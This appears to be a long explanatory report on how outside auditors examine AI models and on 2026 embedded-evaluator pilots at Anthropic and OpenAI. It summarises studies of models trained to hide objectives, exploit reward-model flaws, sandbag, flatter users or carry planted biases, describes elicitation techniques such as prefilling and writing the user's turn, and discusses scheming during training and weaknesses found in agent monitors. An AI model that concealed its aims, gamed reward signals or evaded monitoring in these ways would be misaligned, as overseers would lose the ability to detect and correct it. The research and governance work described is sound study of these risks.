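The original benchmark also contained errors. In 2024 Epoch rechecked a random sample of problems and found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Earlier scores, including both of o3's, are therefore less precise than they looked. Errors in a private test can go unnoticed for a long time because few people can check it. OpenAI, one of the few that could, paid Epoch for an audit of the data in 2026, though Epoch's list of funders doesn't specify whether the audit led to these corrections.

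By then models were close to mastering the test. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 in *GPT-6 Astra*. Later that month Epoch tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the revised private set. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* ranks that model first, with a score of 100%. A perfect score requires solving the problems that Epoch holds out, so a leak can't explain it.

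Unsolved problems remain much harder. AI had solved three of the 50 in Open Problems by the end of July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open questions from a public website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Because the questions are open, no one, including a sponsor, can get the answers in advance. Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a free program that checks each step.

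## An experiment on how access changes what auditors find

Researchers who ask for deeper access to AI models usually argue that it would help them find more problems. An experiment at Anthropic offers some direct evidence. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to identify the aim. The three teams that could use the model's weights and training data all found it, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

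### The hidden aim

Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second AI system that scores the first one's answers. Reward models have flaws, and the model being trained can learn to exploit these instead of giving people better answers.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 such flaws. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained the model on made-up documents that presented the flaws as real discoveries, then trained it to exploit most of them. The model began to exploit the others too, although it had only been trained on documents about them. It seemed to have acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, not just a collection of odd habits. Marks and colleagues also trained it to keep this aim secret.

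The teams had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. They did not know what the model's aim was or how the model had acquired it. A team that noticed chocolate in a strange recipe would have found a symptom but would still have had to work out its cause.

### Training data or weights?

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, examining the model's internal activity and trying unusual prompts. Auditors can examine internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks it down into thousands of "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For example, features related to reward models have no obvious reason to be active while the model writes a recipe. If they are active, the auditor can search the training data for documents about reward models.

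One of the unusual prompts gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal information in its replies may reveal it when writing as the user. This technique doesn't require access to the model's internals, but an ordinary chat API may not allow it.

All three winning teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how a team with only one of them would have done. The training data probably helped more, because it contained documents that described the flaws outright, and a team that found them had most of the answer. Auditors of a commercial model could not count on finding anything so explicit.

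### What a single failure can show

If access made no difference and one of the four teams failed by bad luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only API access. With eight teams, four at each level of access, and four failures by luck, the chance that all four would be API-only teams would be 1 in 70. The API-only team in this experiment may also have been less skilled or had worse ideas.

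Anthropic designed the test, built the model and decided what each team could use. It also does a lot of research on models' internal activity, so a finding that such research helps auditors reflects well on its work. But the finding is also inconvenient for Anthropic, because it gives most outsiders only API access.

The experiment also can't show how often auditors would wrongly flag a harmless model, because every team examined one that was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that included harmless decoys among models that conceal their abilities during tests. When the blind team could examine the models' internal activity but not train them, it classified only one of five correctly and wrongly flagged all three decoys. Once it could train them, it classified two of five correctly.

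### A larger test, with 56 models

Human teams can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer, so researchers have increasingly used AI agents as auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

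With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent:

- 58.0% when the target model continued a piece of raw text, outside the usual chat format
- 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages
- 51.6% when the tool supplied the first words of its reply

White-box tools did worse than these. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations and received the same training against confessing. On models that received the stronger kind, they lowered the rate by more than three percentage points. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses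 roughly cancelled out.

The model that Marks and colleagues built had also learned from documents, so it was probably the kind of model on which white-box tools work unusually well.

These results don't show that API access is enough. Sheshadri and colleagues count raw text completion as a black-box method because the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, but a developer's ordinary API may accept only chat messages. An outsider restricted to chat would be closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%. The agent in the benchmark also couldn't search the training data, which may have been the most valuable access in Anthropic's experiment.

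An agent can also use a good tool badly or not at all. One method adjusts the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but it cut the success rate to 22.3%. The adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In two thirds of the investigations that offered the basic version of raw text completion, the agent never used it. A skilled human with the same tools might have done much better.

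### When a model explains itself

Black-box auditing is easiest when a model gives honest reasons for what it does. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured how much this matters. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Some of the models learned to explain the rule honestly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others. These are its average scores:

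| The model's explanations | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With the best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

The margins of error are about two points either way. When the models were honest, asking them worked at least as well as looking inside them. Otherwise, the best white-box tool, which traces the parts of the input that influenced the decision, added about four or five points. Other kinds of tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. They mostly picked up what the input was about, which the auditor could already see, rather than which parts of it the model used.

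Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what internal access can add. Call the auditor's best possible accuracy without a white-box tool A, and its best possible accuracy with the tool B. Then:

0 ≤ B − A ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information the tool's output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's behaviour and explanations. It is measured in nats, a standard unit of information. If I is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained itself fully and honestly, I is zero and the tool adds nothing.

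Internal access helped more when the auditor had less evidence. With three decisions instead of ten, the best tool's advantage grew to about ten points for models that gave false explanations or none. Knowing the general form of the rule could partly replace access, though real auditors seldom know the form of what they are looking for. A simple program that knew the form but saw only the ten decisions scored 78.5% on models with false explanations, almost the same as the best white-box tool.

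### Planted behaviour and natural behaviour

Researchers had planted a behaviour in each of these models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at odd behaviour that arose by itself. For example, Google's open model Gemma misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the code's two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the investigators renamed them "a" and "b", it gave one wrong answer in 30.

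Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked an AI model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. They then let it use one of three tools for reading the target's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this was true for AI models from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues explain that a behaviour planted by narrow training tends to show up inside the model as a concept unrelated to the prompt. An auditor can therefore look for whatever doesn't belong, and they note that this strategy works on the models Marks and colleagues trained for the original experiment. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually something in the prompt. The tools' output included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output made the connection explicit for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

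The study favoured black-box methods because it covered only behaviour that someone can explain by editing the prompt, which an outsider can do without internal access for $1 or $2 per investigation. Internal tools are more necessary for questions that prompt edits can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but see the internal tools' failure on easier questions as a bad sign for harder ones. The lead author did the work as an Anthropic fellow, with Anthropic staff as co-authors, so the company let a fellow publish a disappointing result about tools it had helped to develop.

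The way researchers build a test model can also affect which tools seem to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many of the models from *Pando* had lost some general ability during training, and a few could no longer give any reason for a decision. When they retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, a tool that turns internal activity into words tended to improve more on the models that had recovered more of their ability.

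Wang and colleagues then audited 163 models of their own, each with a planted bias about a patient's race, gender or age. All three of their white-box tools helped find the racial bias, but one made the age bias harder to find. Auditors without internal access did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

Black-box methods also did well in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). When auditors asked directly about a secret, the best method was to write the first words of the model's answer for it. White-box tools helped less, partly because a model's internal activations may not represent the secret when it refuses to answer.

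### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for deeper access before any of these experiments. It distinguishes white-box access from "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. The winning teams in Anthropic's experiment had some access of both kinds.

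Black-box auditors can't try every input, and they may misjudge why a model did something, since a system can pass a simple test for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased. Auditors who have the weights can search for weaknesses more efficiently. Documentation lets them avoid repeating tests the developer has already run and trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. Such testing works on any kind of model, carries less risk for the developer, and is easy to repeat. It also shows how the system would behave in use, which a study of the system's documents might not.

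The two positions are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being enough. The later benchmarks show that auditors with more access often don't find more with current tools, which weakens an assumption readers might take from Casper and colleagues. But Casper and colleagues mainly argue that access makes more kinds of test possible, and that remains true. An auditor with the weights can also use every black-box method, including those an ordinary API blocks, and can ignore any white-box tool that doesn't help.

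The benchmarks have also tested only part of the access that Casper and colleagues ask for. They mostly compare ways of reading or adjusting a model's internal activity, and don't test access to training data, documents or conversations with staff. The case for these other kinds of access is based more on the questions auditors can answer with them than on any measured success rate.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had. This would be useful whichever kind of access turns out to matter most. Finding no hidden aim is much less reassuring if the team spent a week chatting with the model than if it searched the training data.

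### Why testing the final model may be too late

Even unrestricted access to a finished model doesn't show auditors what happened before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this matters. A company's own staff often use a model long before the public does, and it could do serious harm during that time. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it normally behaves.

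The break-in at Hugging Face is Apollo's main example. According to Rapid7, a security company, OpenAI disclosed that the incident began during an internal test involving GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. An outside team that waited for the final version of the second model would have started its examination after the break-in.

This example strongly supports outside scrutiny of how companies run their internal tests. It gives weaker support to Apollo's more ambitious claim that the training process may reveal a danger the final model conceals.

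Apollo makes that claim in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Apollo is concerned about scheming. A model might show signs of pursuing its own goals partway through training, when its reasoning is still easy to follow, and show none by the end. Outsiders could look for these signs by testing checkpoints or inspecting the data and automated grading used late in training. They could also review a log of how staff responded to each warning sign. A developer that keeps correcting worrying behaviour may remove the symptoms without fixing the cause, even if every correction was reasonable.

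Apollo writes that it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. So no one knows exactly what an assessor should look for. Developers have little reason to share their most sensitive data with people whose methods are unproven, but outsiders can't develop the methods without the data. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

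Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports a joint finding with OpenAI that as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users have asked for. Researchers need checkpoints to see such a trend. But this tendency grew stronger during training rather than disappearing from view, so a good test of the final model might also have detected it.

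Apollo also plans to carry out training-run assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. But part of its case doesn't depend on scheming. The UK AI Security Institute also describes testing at intervals over a model's life as a better approach, for example when a model in training beats the previous best or when a developer gives a released model new tools. Assessments during training can also run alongside the developer's work, whereas a test of the final model either delays the release or has to fit into the few days before it.

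### What public and open models are enough for

Many important findings require no access to a company's internal systems. Anthropic's fellows used public access to demonstrate subliminal learning and blackmail by AI agents, and most of the evidence about auditing comes from open models. Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used a Google model with 2 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues at Northeastern University mostly used a Meta model with 8 billion. Anyone can download these models, examine every weight, plant a behaviour and check whether an auditor finds it. In one respect this is better than access to a commercial model, because the researchers know what the auditor should find.

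They can also publish everything. Zhong and colleagues released all 720 models, which let Wang and colleagues discover that training had damaged some of them. If a developer had owned the models and kept them private, the damage might have gone unnoticed.

Even work on open models sometimes benefits from a developer's help. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in an open Meta model, but they produced some of the training conversations with a helpful-only version of Claude, which the public can't use. Most of the team were Anthropic fellows or employees. A university group could probably have found a substitute, though perhaps with more effort or worse data.

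Results on open models may not carry over to a commercial one, though. A method that works on a model with 8 billion weights may fail on a much larger one, and the training that produces a commercial model is far more complicated than planting a single bias. Checking requires trying the method on the commercial model, and anything beyond a black-box test needs the developer's cooperation.

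## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

A few organisations do get this kind of cooperation. METR has tested models in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023, and in autumn 2026 both companies agreed to let outside assessors work inside them. Unlike fellows, who get money but no internal access, METR and at least one other assessor get internal access and take no money. The academics who studied the 2020 US election with Meta also had internal access and took no money. Developers pay little for this research but keep some control over the report.

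### How METR pays for its work

METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. Its money comes from donors such as the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, and from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute also supports it, and it earns a little by advising the European AI Office. METR cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers.

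According to METR's *Updates*, the organisation raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026, roughly seven times what the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023. With this much money from elsewhere, METR could still pay its staff if it lost a developer's goodwill. But it would lose its access and could then study only models that are already public, as it has done with those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

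METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers measure and price the use of their models. It describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Whether they count as payment depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists API credits among the forms of compensation the company offers outside assessors, while METR treats tokens as separate from payment. If METR refused them, it would spend part of its donors' money on the products of the companies it assesses. But relying on free tokens from a developer gives an organisation one more reason to avoid conflict with that developer.

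METR promises secrecy in exchange for access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers have some reason to worry about sharing secrets with a small nonprofit. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys, which gave access only to public models, and later probed its public infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

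### OpenAI's approval of a 2025 review

METR's secrecy agreements have sometimes also given the developer power over what METR published. One example is its review of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025 with weights anyone can download. Once the weights were public, OpenAI could not stop a malicious user from training away the model's safeguards. So before the release, OpenAI tried this itself, training the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity to see whether it would reach what the company calls "High" capability.

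METR reviewed whether the experiment was sound. Under the narrow scope OpenAI set, METR's recommendations had to be ones OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight, apparently because METR considered one more only partly addressed.

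METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for what counts as "High". OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked for one material change. METR had mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version when describing how the company responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so METR removed the reference. It reported the deletion in a footnote and wrote that its conclusions had not changed.

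The published review includes the criticism that OpenAI had not released its criteria, so the company evidently didn't use its power of approval to suppress criticism. Keeping drafts confidential is also ordinary practice. Still, the deletion affected METR's account of the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI hadn't fully met, and readers can't tell what changed between the two versions.

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to submit any publication for written approval, which OpenAI described as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contracts treated the output of models not yet available to the public as confidential, along with "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An assessor bound by that last clause would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers which kinds of information it had agreed to withhold. OpenAI seems to have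 given this permission at least sometimes, because METR has described its agreement. OpenAI also stated that no payment depended on the results of an assessment.

A right to approve a report is much stronger than a right to redact it, because a developer with the right to approve can block the whole report rather than only remove certain information. The agreements that assessors have described since September 2026 mostly provide for redaction.

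### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and announced on 15 October that METR had started.

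According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information only.

Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories, which weakens the limit considerably. Much of the evidence an assessor would need to cite in a report on how quickly a company's models are improving could count as the compute and training information that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish.

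METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, to study the speed of its research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They started about two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team, and their effort was equal to that of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

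METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, was due to AI.

Part of the evidence for this is public. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. But most of the key evidence is redacted, so readers depend heavily on METR's judgement for the overall conclusion.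 METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the report still raised concerns that leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people in the field called for regulation. The main conclusion of an outsider with access can evidently influence people even when most of the supporting evidence is missing.

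Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. It gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. Anthropic holds that an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard better than a firm that relies on evaluation contracts for its income would.

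### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it would be checking.

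METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has also worked out of Constellation, a research centre that also provides desks for OpenAI's fellows and hosts some developers' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

Gyges is right about authority, and METR can't solve that problem through professionalism. If METR published something that Anthropic found intolerable, the company could end the arrangement and suffer only damage to its reputation. The argument about social ties is harder to weigh. Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and most of those people know each other, so a rule as strict as the one for accountants might exclude everyone qualified. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict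 it can't remove. Its public statement about Anthropic's redactions also suggests that pleasing the company isn't its top priority.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the terms address little of this criticism. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A law guaranteeing access would put evaluators in a position much closer to a bank examiner's than any promise from the company could.

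### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei's proposal with a similar pledge. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

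Apollo Research has the broadest question. A team of six is to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plan, Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
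- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, records of when staff had intervened in training, and conversations with researchers. Apollo had asked for much the same material when it argued that testing a finished model may come too late.

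Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a smaller task. It will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's employees, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will also be able to use the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts of past training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

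METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will look for harmful behaviour during the run that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. In an earlier three-week exercise, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several previously unknown weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents.

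Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessment written mainly for the company does less to inform anyone else. Mowshowitz also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. This puts Goodfire in an unusual position for an assessor, because its client might still want to buy it.

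| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None; free tokens | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing | None | Unclear |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Whether models subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI's own alignment tests | One large training run; monitoring planned next | Monitoring and debugging of training |
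| Approval of staff | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI approves each person | Unclear | Unclear |
| Contact with employees | About 15 interviews for the study of research speed | Pre-approved employees; others only once OpenAI knows | Unclear | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
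| Publication | METR publishes; no veto | Two public reports | Public report, with nothing on internal-only models | Independent, though OpenAI can ask for delays | Some findings, as work progresses |

Payment is the least troubling of these terms. Transluce and METR accept no payment. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer compensation to all its outside assessors, so Apollo and Goodfire may have accepted some. A fee that doesn't depend on the result probably influences an assessor less than the hope of being invited back, and unpaid assessors have that hope too.

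OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff is more of a problem. The company can screen people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, all reasonable grounds, but it might reject a public critic if it interpreted "conflict of interest" broadly. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this. But Transluce knew the condition when it chose its team, and could have left out its most outspoken critics of OpenAI to avoid trouble.

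OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding about the company's conduct. If an assessor reported that OpenAI had ignored a warning, a later fix wouldn't change that, and a delay would mainly help the company prepare its response.

### What the assessors can't publish

Transluce may study at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it. Its public reports will cover only models that OpenAI has released. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee.

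This restriction removes much of the public benefit of inside access. Outsiders can already study released models, though with less detail and without the raw reasoning. They can't study models that only the company uses, and the break-in at Hugging Face involved one of those. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on its newest internal one, the committee would learn both findings, but the public would learn only the first.

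The restriction may end for a model once OpenAI releases it. In the contracts that OpenAI excerpted in 2025, a model counted as non-public only if it was still unreleased when the assessor proposed to publish. Even if the same rule applies to Transluce, the restriction would last indefinitely for a model that OpenAI abandoned because it behaved badly, which might be the most instructive case.

Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation". For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor failed during part of a training run, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records if it has the relevant ones. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the failure. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but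 it can't repeat what the engineer said.

Such a rule is reasonable because employees sometimes misremember things or know only part of the story, and a casual remark over lunch is poor evidence for a public accusation. But when Apollo requests attestation, it reveals to OpenAI what it has heard. If only three people worked on that monitor, the company could make a good guess about who had talked.

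The list of approved employees makes this worse. According to NPR, if someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be informed before they have a substantive conversation. So the employees who most need to speak privately, because they think their managers are hiding something, can't do so with the embedded assessors.

### The right to report one's own restrictions

Each of these limits would do more damage if the assessors couldn't disclose it. A reader who doesn't know that a report was redacted will assume the assessor found nothing else important. The assessors have therefore negotiated a right to describe the conditions they worked under. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement.

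METR used this right to report Anthropic's redactions. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects readers' ability to judge its conclusions. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That last provision may be the most useful, because a report would not otherwise show that access had been refused.

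Disclosing redactions and refusals also gives the developer a reason to make fewer of them. Anthropic could remove METR's evidence, but not without readers knowing, and news about the report mentioned the redactions. A company such as OpenAI may be more willing to grant a request if it expects a refusal to be made public.

But this right only lets assessors tell readers where evidence is missing. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed. And if the facts are embarrassing enough, a company will accept a visible gap rather than reveal them. It also matters who decides whether a gap is worth mentioning. Transluce can disclose that OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions, which leaves room to argue over whether smaller effects count. It can appeal disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives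 and the board's Safety and Security Committee, all of whom belong to OpenAI or the foundation connected with it.

Transluce will document its conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should operate. Without a common standard, each assessor chooses which restrictions to mention and how to describe them. If METR, Apollo and Transluce all reported on the same points, readers could compare their restrictions, such as whether each was barred from discussing internal models, and could more easily notice when a developer offered worse terms than the year before. This would largely satisfy Casper and colleagues' wish for auditors to disclose what access they had.

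Transluce has promised to document conditions against the AEF-1 standard, which doesn't guarantee that those conditions will meet it. An assessor could follow AEF-1 scrupulously in its report and still have to record that the access was too poor to support a conclusion.

### Altman's promise of "employee-like access"

Altman pledged in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Several researchers told NPR that the November programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

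Von Arx wants interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor with a fixed list of documents can check what the company thought to record, but can't ask about a problem they have never heard of. Outsiders often learn of such problems from a conversation or an old Slack thread.

Two of the assessors agree with much of this. Transluce said at the outset that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research set out its standards and warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo later said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

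By December the complaint had become more specific. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, said that in OpenAI's view the team's job extended only to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought this could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result.

If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR spent on its study of Anthropic. But more time studying one part of one model's training won't show them what happened in the rest. Narrow access also can't confirm claims like Apollo's. One example of a model trying to subvert its training would disprove the claim that models never attempted it, but to support that claim, Apollo would have to search widely enough that it would probably have found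 an example if one existed.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and share what it learns with the industry. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance for frontier models, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the "most sensitive tools and models" that OpenAI's own researchers work with.

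Some of this is persuasive. The criticism began within two days of the announcement, a pilot is a reasonable way to find out which rules work, and Transluce expects to see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had. A developer also has to worry that an assessor will work for a competitor next, as METR does at Anthropic. The claim about standards is weaker, because OpenAI could have started from AEF-1 and Apollo's principles, even if they are incomplete or not widely accepted. Altman also did not promise to begin with narrow access and widen it later.

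Mowshowitz argues that people should welcome the pilots, because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but should also insist that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the programme fulfils a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But if OpenAI now measures itself only against the accord, it has replaced Altman's pledge with a less demanding promise.

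### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Assessors who interview employees depend on their willingness to be candid. OpenAI may have affected that willingness among its staff when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company announced the firings on 9 October, and the Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

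OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, who said that talking to METR was part of the job, reported being told that the problem was how this was done. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

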